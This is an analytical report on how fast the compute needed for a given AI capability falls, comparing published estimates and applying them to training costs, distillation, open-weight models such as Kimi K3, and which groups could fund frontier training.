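In the best-known early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained later image classifiers and counted the compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier. The best design of 2019 needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass, so it took 44 times less compute. The compute required therefore halved every 16 months, which is about a 1.7-fold reduction a year.

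Even this fairly clean measurement depended on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) pointed out in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that the choice of target matters more. Progress looks slow when the target is easy, because early models can reach it with a little more compute, and very fast when the target is hard, because they might need an almost unlimited amount. The estimated pace can differ about tenfold between easy and hard targets. Using an equation fitted to more than a hundred image models, they estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

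Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded each one's parameters, training tokens, publication date and prediction error on standard collections of text. They then fitted an equation of this form:

error = A ÷ (parameters × g₁)^α + B ÷ (training tokens × g₂)^β

The factors g₁ and g₂ grow exponentially with the publication date, so a newer model performs like an older one that had more parameters and more training tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two factors multiply. If each doubled every 17 months, for example, better methods would have the same effect as doubling compute every 8.5 months.

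In the fitted model, the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3), which is the source of the widely quoted figure of three times a year.

The equation behind the estimate assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good methods, although some are clearly ahead. If the developers with the best methods also tend to use the most compute, the equation can confuse the effect of better methods with the effect of more compute. Ho now calls this criticism of his own paper potentially devastating, because the true rate of growth could be as much as nine times slower. The data also stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so they miss most of what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning.

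*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used a different method and reached a similar estimate, with algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year. It measured models by the length of software task they can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. To see how much additional compute lengthens those tasks, it compared models of different sizes within two families, where the methods stay the same. The estimate combines that comparison with a model of how compute drives research.

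### Sixteen-fold or sixty-fold

Aaron Scher reached much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He looked only at catch-up, using models from 2023 to 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For each score threshold, in steps of five points, he fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The table gives seven of his twelve lines.

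| Score reached | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2-fold |

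The median of the twelve lines is a 16-fold fall each year. Scher also calculated a weighted mean on a logarithmic scale and got 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. He chose the weights by judgement and gave none to thresholds of 50 or more.

The gap between 16 and 60 comes largely from the line for 45 points. Without that line, the same weights give a mean of about 25-fold. The line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took an unusually large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, and Scher notes that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Grok 3 is only part of the explanation, though, because the line still falls more than 3,000-fold a year when Grok 3 is left out.

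Scher expected catch-up progress of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. He took other studies into account instead of adopting either average as his forecast.

As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and scored higher. That 11-fold fall in training compute is equivalent to about 46-fold a year.

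### Objections and replies

Several readers questioned how much of this was real progress. Newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and the benchmark questions and answers leak into training text over time. Both effects raise the scores of recent small models without improving their other work as much. Scher accepted these as important limitations. Ho thinks they should lower the estimates only a little, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

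Another objection was that reasoning models need less training for a given score but more computing each time someone uses them. In Scher's own pair of models, the newer one was 11 times cheaper to train but generated about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests. He estimated that running the tests cost $38 with the newer model, 11 times the $3.40 it cost with the older one.

Scher replied that running cost hardly matters for the most worrying uses. In one study, for example, a model produced working software exploits for about $24 each. His critic answered that the hardest tasks models can now do are expensive enough for the cost to matter. Running cost does matter to a group that wants to run many copies of a model, but hardly matters to one that needs a few successes.

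Scher acknowledged that the data leave out closed models whose training compute isn't public. OpenAI's o1 plausibly reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If it had been included, the line for that level would have started lower and fallen less steeply. The critic agreed that this was a weakness, but thought that missing models would usually make the estimate too low.

The same critic suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which both used a lot of compute relative to their ability, were responsible for the result. Scher repeated the calculation without them. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted mean fell to 44-fold. The critic withdrew the claim but still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so much with choices that shouldn't matter.

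They disagreed less about the following year. In September 2025 a DeepSeek model trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP scored 65.9 on the index. Scher predicted that a year later someone would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall, and agreed that a threefold fall per year was too low an estimate for catch-up. Google's much newer Gemini 4 Argon scores only 53, so Artificial Analysis has evidently changed the index's scale, and current scores can't be used to test either prediction.

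Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had already tried a similar approach. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), they used a single scale to compare models that had taken different tests, and estimated a 6-fold fall a year. When they drew lines as Scher did, the median was about 10-fold, and individual results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. They trusted the lines less than their equation and put them in an appendix. Scher replied that the equation depended on 12 models from Meta's Llama families, fewer than he had used.

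### Why similar figures can mean different things

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also report roughly threefold annual progress, but they measured the cost of using models. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. To separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can offer, so prices stay close to the cost of running them. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they found that the computation needed to get the same score fell 3-fold a year.

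That figure doesn't show what it costs to train a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to the better-suited question of whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more chips. He combines it with three estimates based on training to get about 2.5-fold a year, and notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the estimates agree on around three or four times a year only by coincidence. Ho and colleagues measured training, Gundlach and colleagues measured use, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4-fold a year for something broader. Amodei's rate would compound to a 16,000-fold gain over seven years, which Byrnes finds impossible to believe.

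Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%. The company may count this as a 1.5-fold improvement in its methods, but an outsider, who sees the same utilisation on more chips, has already counted the gain as additional compute.

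By his estimate, improvements to the core training method since 2018 add up to less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. Better data and better use of the hardware account for most of the rest. Byrnes admits that he has no experience of training language models, but he has a real case to test his account on. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, the engineer Andrej Karpathy matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks with a small model called nanochat, which cost $73. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold fall might break down:

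| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better training methods | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The factors are guesses, chosen to be plausible and to multiply to the actual 600-fold fall in cost. That fall includes cheaper hardware and works out to 2.5-fold a year.

### Gains that depend on scale

Some improvements help more in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations made little difference, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 22-fold improvement in efficiency, but a model with all the innovations was only 8 times as efficient. Even including published estimates for innovations they did not test,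 the total was under 100-fold from 2012 to 2023.

The main exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a lower error, which takes more compute. Extending the trend to about 10^22 FLOP, the typical training run of a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold reduction in compute.

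A 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and training text also matters more in large runs. Together with the smaller innovations, it brings the total gain to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two improvements that depend on the size of the run account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, much of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured came from developers applying a few good ideas at increasingly large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that for training runs held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 8. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which new methods bring no further gains unless training compute also grows.

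Epoch AI notes that the experiments with LSTMs stayed under 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond them. The experiments also did not test the effect of better data.

"Small" here means 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 at 35% utilisation performs in about half a minute. A group with $1 million could rent enough H100s at $2 an hour for about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is well above the scale at which the study puts the total gain at 3,360-fold, so the group would get the full benefit of the Transformer. Scale matters more for the claim that training runs thousands of times smaller will soon match today's best capabilities.

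### The record and the typical developer

Catch-up progress measures the fall in the least compute any developer has used to reach a given capability, and most developers use far more than that minimum. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to separate the gains that all developers shared from those specific to one company or one model.

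Progress shared across developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. The least compute any model needed to reach a fairly low score fell much faster. Among ten major developers, it fell 50-fold in a little over two years, or about 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

Compute efficiency also varies widely between models. Some companies used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as the typical small developer. Among models from a single company, those near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom, after adjusting for release date. A new group that spends as much as the record-holder did should therefore expect a worse model.

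This partly explains why the estimates differ. Rates of around 3-fold a year describe what an average developer gains from generally available methods, while rates of 10-fold to 20-fold describe the best result anyone achieves on benchmarks with all the help available from existing models. Ho's best guess for training as a whole, including post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He also mentions that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a rate at the lower end, 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

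Estimates in policy papers differ just as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, based on the 2024 study alone. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3-fold to 60-fold a year because it includes Scher's estimate.

### What a $490 million capability costs later

Grok 4's training run cost an estimated $490 million in mid-2025. If the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor r each year and the price of computing stays the same, the cost after t years is

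$490 million ÷ r^t.

| Yearly fall | Cost in mid-2026 | Cost in mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Scher's interval) | $245 million | $122 million |
| 3-fold | $163 million | $54 million |
| 20-fold (Scher's expectation) | $25 million | $1.2 million |
| 200-fold (high end of Scher's interval) | $2.5 million | $12,000 |

After two years, the run would still need a well-funded start-up if the rate of price decline were 3-fold, but a university laboratory could afford it if the rate were 20-fold. These prices cover only the final run. If the ratio of total R&D compute to final-run compute were the same as at MiniMax or OpenAI, a developer doing a $1.2 million run would spend about $5 million to $13 million on R&D compute in total.

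The starting price may also be too high. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Grok 4 was probably an expensive way to reach that level, since a fivefold fall every month would compound to about 240 million-fold a year. Starting from about $100 million instead would divide every figure in the table by about five.

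The $12,000 figure shows where this kind of calculation stops being reliable. It implies that someone could match Grok 4 with 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about a twenty-fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 and enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens. At the same rate, the cost would fall to 31 cents after another two years.

No evidence supports a 40,000-fold fall. Most of Scher's lines cover less than a year, and the steepest ones depend on a few models. A rate measured over a few months can reflect one-time savings, such as replacing a wasteful first attempt. A 40,000-fold fall is also five times the largest that Mertens and colleagues found, which was for a low score that early models had reached inefficiently. Ho and colleagues saw no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they warn that their results are not compelling evidence that extremely small models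 can match much larger ones.

The table also applies Scher's one-year interval to two years, so its bottom row assumes two extremely fast years in a row. If the two years varied independently, the 80% interval for mid-2027 would run from about $47,000 to $32 million. But much of the uncertainty is about the underlying rate, which would affect both years, so the right interval lies somewhere between this one and the range in the table.

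### The 2024 forecast of a thousandfold fall

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, projected that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability would fall about 1,000-fold within five years if trends continued, or about 4-fold a year. CNAS put the halving time for the compute required at eight to nine months, which gives a 100-fold to 180-fold fall over five years. Cheaper hardware would have to supply the remaining factor of 6 to 10.

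The forecast dates from March 2024, so a little over half of the period has passed, and costs should by now have fallen about 45-fold. The best record for a single level starts with GPT-4, the first model in Scher's data to score above 20. His line for the compute needed to reach that score falls about 150-fold in the 28 months to July 2025, from 2 × 10^25 FLOP to roughly 1.3 × 10^23. CNAS's rate, which includes cheaper hardware, would have given a 25-fold fall over the same time. Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold fall among major developers, which is also faster than the forecast, as 4-fold a year would have given about 20-fold over the same period.

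Hardware has reduced costs less than CNAS expected, at least for groups that rent, because an H100 costs more per hour now than it did in 2024. But the compute needed has fallen enough to make up for this. At $2 an hour and 35% utilisation, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $200,000, compared with roughly $80 million for GPT-4's run at the rental prices of its time. This 400-fold fall applies only to the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, and later developers could train for those benchmarks.

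Nanochat's 600-fold fall in cost over seven years works out to just under 100-fold in five, a tenth of what CNAS projected. GPT-2's training run was tiny by current standards, so scale may explain part of the difference. But nanochat is one of the few cases in which someone trained the cheaper model and published the cost.

CNAS also expected developers restricted to older chips by export controls to pay about ten times as much for training by 2027 and to trail the frontier by two to three years. These figures are consistent, since methods that improve 2.7-fold a year take about 2.3 years to offset a tenfold difference in cost. CNAS said the lag estimate depended on improved methods remaining widely available, and noted that some leading laboratories had already begun to withhold information about their most advanced models.

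## What followers inherit from the frontier

A developer that starts training today can build on a lot of work that others paid for. It can read about methods that worked, download models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and pay to use stronger models to generate training examples. Each of these removes a different part of the cost, so whether the developer builds its model "independently" depends on which ones it uses.

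| What the follower uses | Cost it reduces | Cost that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods and code | Experiments, some engineering | Data, pre-training, post-training |
| Outputs of stronger models | Training examples, some training compute | Most of pre-training, usually some reinforcement learning |
| Open weights | Pre-training, with the data and experiments behind it | Post-training |

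### Published methods

Moonshot AI did its own pre-training for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, but took much of the design from DeepSeek's papers. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, traces K3's compressed form of attention to DeepSeek-V2 and its method of spreading work evenly across experts to DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot improved on V3's method by calculating the whole correction for an overloaded expert at once instead of making it in small fixed steps.

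Moonshot's work has in turn helped others. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model from a South Korean government programme. The model uses DeepSeek's form of attention, and its developers drew on Moonshot's findings about Kimi K2 in choosing the number of attention heads.

Followers also benefit from knowing that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

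Epoch AI doubts that copying the leaders' methods can make up for having a tenth of their compute. The leaders read the followers' papers too, so both sides gain. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime.

Published material is also incomplete. Diogenes's *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot released six code repositories with K3 under permissive licences. But its fast attention software covers only the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. Training also needs a backward pass, and codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* points out that Moonshot has kept its version closed. Data is even harder to get. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full data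 recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### What Kimi K3 cost

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Moonshot acknowledged in its launch post that K3 was weaker overall than the best closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was small on the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 scored 57.1 points, against 59.9 for Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The next open-weight model scored 51.1. codepointer puts K3 fourth of 580 models on that index, while Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, puts it third at release.

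On some tests, the gap is larger than the average. K3 scored 23.4% on CritPt, a test of research-level reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%. *Kimi K3*, by arxiviq, reports that K3 was good at finding software flaws but failed to produce a working exploit in 75% of the tests that involved taking control of an operating system's core.

Moonshot says that Kimi K3's methods reach K2's prediction error with 2.5 times fewer training FLOP. K2 was a year older, so the gain is about 2.5 times per year. That is slower than most estimates of catch-up progress, but it covers only pre-training. The gain doesn't mean K3 was cheaper to train than K2, because K3 has more than three times as many active parameters.

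Moonshot apparently has not said how many tokens it trained K3 on, which chips it used or what the run cost. Codepointer's and arxiviq's detailed summaries of its 47-page technical report include none of these details, so K3's training cost can only be bounded.

Moonshot's newer model has 104.2 billion active parameters, so each trillion tokens of pre-training takes about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), and probably used at least as many for this larger model a year later. DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro. If Moonshot kept K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters, it used about 50 trillion. The table uses the same utilisation and price ranges as for V4-Pro.

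| Training tokens | FLOP | 35% utilisation, $1.50 an hour | 25%, $2 | 15%, $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | $12 million | $22 million | $55 million |
| 33 trillion | 2.1 × 10^25 | $25 million | $46 million | $116 million |
| 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10^25 | $38 million | $70 million | $176 million |

The middle row is the most plausible, since Epoch AI puts the training compute of Moonshot's previous base model, Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 30 trillion tokens. The true figure could be above the top of the range if Moonshot used still more text.

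This excludes post-training, for which Moonshot trained nine teacher models. Post-training and evaluations together used 51 million isolated test environments. If Moonshot's ratio of total R&D compute to final-run compute was the same as MiniMax's or OpenAI's, and its final run cost $46 million, its total R&D compute would have cost $200 million to $480 million.

The middle estimate is about a sixtieth of the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP that an outsider estimated for Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. If both estimates are right, Moonshot came within three index points of Fable 5 using a small fraction of its pre-training compute. Neither company has confirmed its figure, and either estimate could easily be off by several-fold.

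### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation gives a follower worked examples that it would otherwise have to discover through reinforcement learning or pay experts to write. The clearest evidence comes from training Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The table shows how well the models did after this training, using figures collected by Epoch AI. AIME and MATH consist of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions.

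| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, according to Epoch. They would cost about $9,000 at R1's launch price of $2.19 per million output tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once would take 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 600 H100-hours, and cost another $1,200. The follower gets most of R1's mathematical ability for about $10,000, plus the cost of choosing the problems and checking the answers. But that price depends on other companies having already trained both models.

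The compute that distillation saves across a broad range of tasks is harder to estimate. Without distillation, a developer would need several times more pre-training compute to match the distilled models on GPQA, and orders of magnitude more to match them on MATH. Epoch finds such a large difference suspicious because it suggests that the result depends heavily on the test. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times" but doesn't close it.

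In the table, the smallest models lose much of the teacher's ability on harder tests. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. Getting a model to reason well in many settings usually takes reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error, so a developer still has to pay for that training and the environments it uses.

Leading developers clearly think distillation matters. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Google has complained that one actor prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to copy its abilities, according to Fast Company Middle East. A developer can restrict its strongest models to selected customers, which would stop everyone else from distilling them.

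### Building on an open base

Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 instead of pre-training its own base. Renting enough chips to pre-train K2.5 would have cost about $13 million, assuming 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Cursor also avoided the experiments and failed runs behind K2.5. By the standard used here, Cursor adapted the model that Moonshot built.

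Adapting a very large model is still demanding. A start-up called Applied Compute had to redesign parts of its training software to train a coding agent on top of K3. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, write that adjusting all of K3's parameters puts extraordinary stress on training, communication and storage systems, though their company sells the service they describe. Training takes several times as much memory as running a model, because the chips must also hold a correction for every parameter and a record of earlier corrections.

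Moonshot kept a reinforcement learning experiment with very long inputs within a few hundred GPUs, according to codepointer. Renting 300 GPUs for 30 days would cost about $600,000 at October's transaction price for the H100, or $2.3 million at the late-November price for the newer B300. A group with $10 million could afford several such experiments on K3, but probably not K3's pre-training.

### Running a downloaded model

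Downloading K3 is free, but running it takes a powerful server. Moonshot stores the model's 2.8 trillion weights as 4-bit numbers, which take up about 1.4 terabytes. The Kimi K3 model card lists a Dell server with B300 chips as compatible. The server's eight chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough for the weights and the text the model is working on.

Renting the server at $10.85 per chip-hour would cost $87 an hour, or about $760,000 a year. Buying the equipment might cost a similar amount. Eight chips as fast as the GB200 would cost about $620,000 at the earlier estimate of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, which includes a share of the data centre.

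A group that needs only occasional answers would pay much less by using Moonshot's own service, which charged $15 per million output tokens at launch. The $87 needed to rent a server for an hour would buy 5.8 million output tokens, ignoring the lower charge for input. Moonshot's service generated about 33 tokens a second for each request. At that speed, a rented server would have to handle about 50 requests at once, without a break, to match Moonshot's price. Running the model privately makes sense for a group that has a lot of work or doesn't want the developer to see or refuse its requests.

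K3 is also expensive to run for an open-weight model. Taboga reports that running the Artificial Analysis test suite cost $2,437 with K3, $5,631 with Fable 5 and $712 with GLM-5.2, the next-best open-weight model. K3's token price was less than a third of Fable 5's, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as the median model.

Smaller models can run on a personal computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the frontier's performance within a year. Larger models can do serious work at moderate cost. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit.

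Serving many customers requires computing capacity as well as the model's weights. Moonshot had K3's weights but had to pause new subscriptions after the launch because it did not have enough capacity.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports this lag in days. On 3 December 2026, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind.

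Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. In October, it repeated the comparison with an index of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed model had reached six to seven months earlier.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared an earlier model, GLM-5.2, with individual closed models. GLM-5.2 performed like a Claude model from February 2026 on short cybersecurity tasks, and like one from November 2025 on simulated networks, which take many more steps. AISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

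DeepSeek's own, less formal estimate is that V4-Pro trails the frontier by about three to six months. *DeepSeek-V4* bases this on reasoning benchmarks, where the model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimate covers only reasoning, and the report says V4-Pro also trails in knowledge.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag the frontier by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train models for public tests, so the longer lag is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work. These comparisons also leave out the stronger models that leading laboratories have not released.

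A backward-looking lag also doesn't predict how long a follower will need to reach today's best model. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* treats that time separately, as the forward-looking gap. It depends on the follower's future compute and staff. The distance in points can change suddenly. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out on 23 October, three points behind the leader (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

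### Why a lag in months is not a ratio of costs

A follower's lag measures only when it reached a given level of capability, so it can't be used to work out how much compute the follower needed. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run of four months ago used about 60% as much compute as today's largest. A follower four months behind could have used more or less than 60% of the leader's compute to reach the same level.

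The models below, from Epoch's data, are a good example. Their scores on Epoch's capabilities index have overlapping margins of error, so the models are roughly equal.

| Model | Release | Score | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 × 10^24 |

Kimi K2.5 came out about six months after the closed models Grok 4 and GPT-5. It used about one-ninetieth of Grok 4's estimated compute and about one-eleventh of GPT-5's, so the compute ratios differ widely even though the lag is about the same. Epoch calls its compute estimates for both closed models speculative.

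The reverse can happen too. A developer with poor methods could spend as much as the leader and still be a year behind.

The published lags describe the world's best open-weight developers, which are not small groups in the usual sense. After K3's release, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, according to Taboga. A group with less money or skill will probably be further behind if it does its own pre-training. If it downloads K3.1 Pro instead, then on that day it is as close to the frontier as Moonshot's public release, whatever its budget.

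### If open releases stopped

Much of the recent low-cost work depends on models that other developers released for free. The $10,000 distillation needed both R1 and Qwen2.5, and Cursor and Applied Compute needed Moonshot's models. If developers stopped publishing weights, groups could still use existing copies and published methods, but the base models available to them would stop improving. A group that relied on downloads would then fall another month behind every month, apart from any gains it made through post-training.

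To get a newer base model, the group would have to do its own pre-training. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, $10 million buys about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what K2.5 took. If the group also had to pay for experiments, in the same proportion as MiniMax, it would have $2.3 million left for the run, enough for 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about half of what K2 took in 2025. Better methods would make the model stronger than this comparison with K2 suggests, but it would be far from the frontier.

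A complete stop to open-weight releases looks unlikely because so many developers would have to make the same choice, though individual companies do change their policies. Epoch AI notes that Meta argued for open models in 2024 and later backed away from them, and that Alibaba has moved towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. According to Mozilla, a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and politicians in Washington debated a ban but decided against it.

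Some organisations also publish for reasons other than profit. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Ai2, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Marin as groups that release training data and code along with the weights. A public consortium in Switzerland has done the same with a model trained on public supercomputers. Small groups could keep building on such releases, but so far the open-weight models closest to the frontier have come from companies like Moonshot, which can stop publishing at any time.

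## Which groups could pay, and whether money is enough

A group's wealth, its yearly income and the cash it could put into one project are very different sums. Published figures usually give wealth or income, and most groups have already committed nearly all their income to other uses.

### Universities and volunteer collectives

Academic groups usually pay for large models with grants or borrowed computer time. BLOOM, for example, used about $1.2 million of a grant. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the non-profit institute Ai2 $152 million over five years for open models. That is about $30 million a year, and much of Nvidia's half is equipment.

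Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model released in 2025. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Renting the chips for this would cost about $14 million, assuming 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. But the Swiss state owns the supercomputer they used, so Apertus doesn't show what academics can do without a government.

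Collectives that train over the internet work on a smaller scale. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) describes one of the largest such efforts, the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B. Training a model of that size would cost about $700,000 in chip time per trillion tokens at 35% utilisation, and more on scattered machines.

### Start-ups, billionaires and foundations

Start-ups have by far the most money that they can legally and practically spend on training. In *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, analyzed six young laboratories with famous founders. The five that have closed a funding round have each raised about $1 billion to $8 billion. Ordinary AI start-ups have far less, and even MiniMax and Z.ai, which trained competitive models, spent only about $140 million and $220 million on R&D compute in a year.

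A few individuals could pay for a frontier run themselves. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported that SpaceX's stock market listing could make Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire. Most of the roughly 3,000 billionaires Forbes counted in 2025 are much poorer, and someone with $1 billion would have to sell everything to cover the estimated cost of a run like Claude Mythos 5's.

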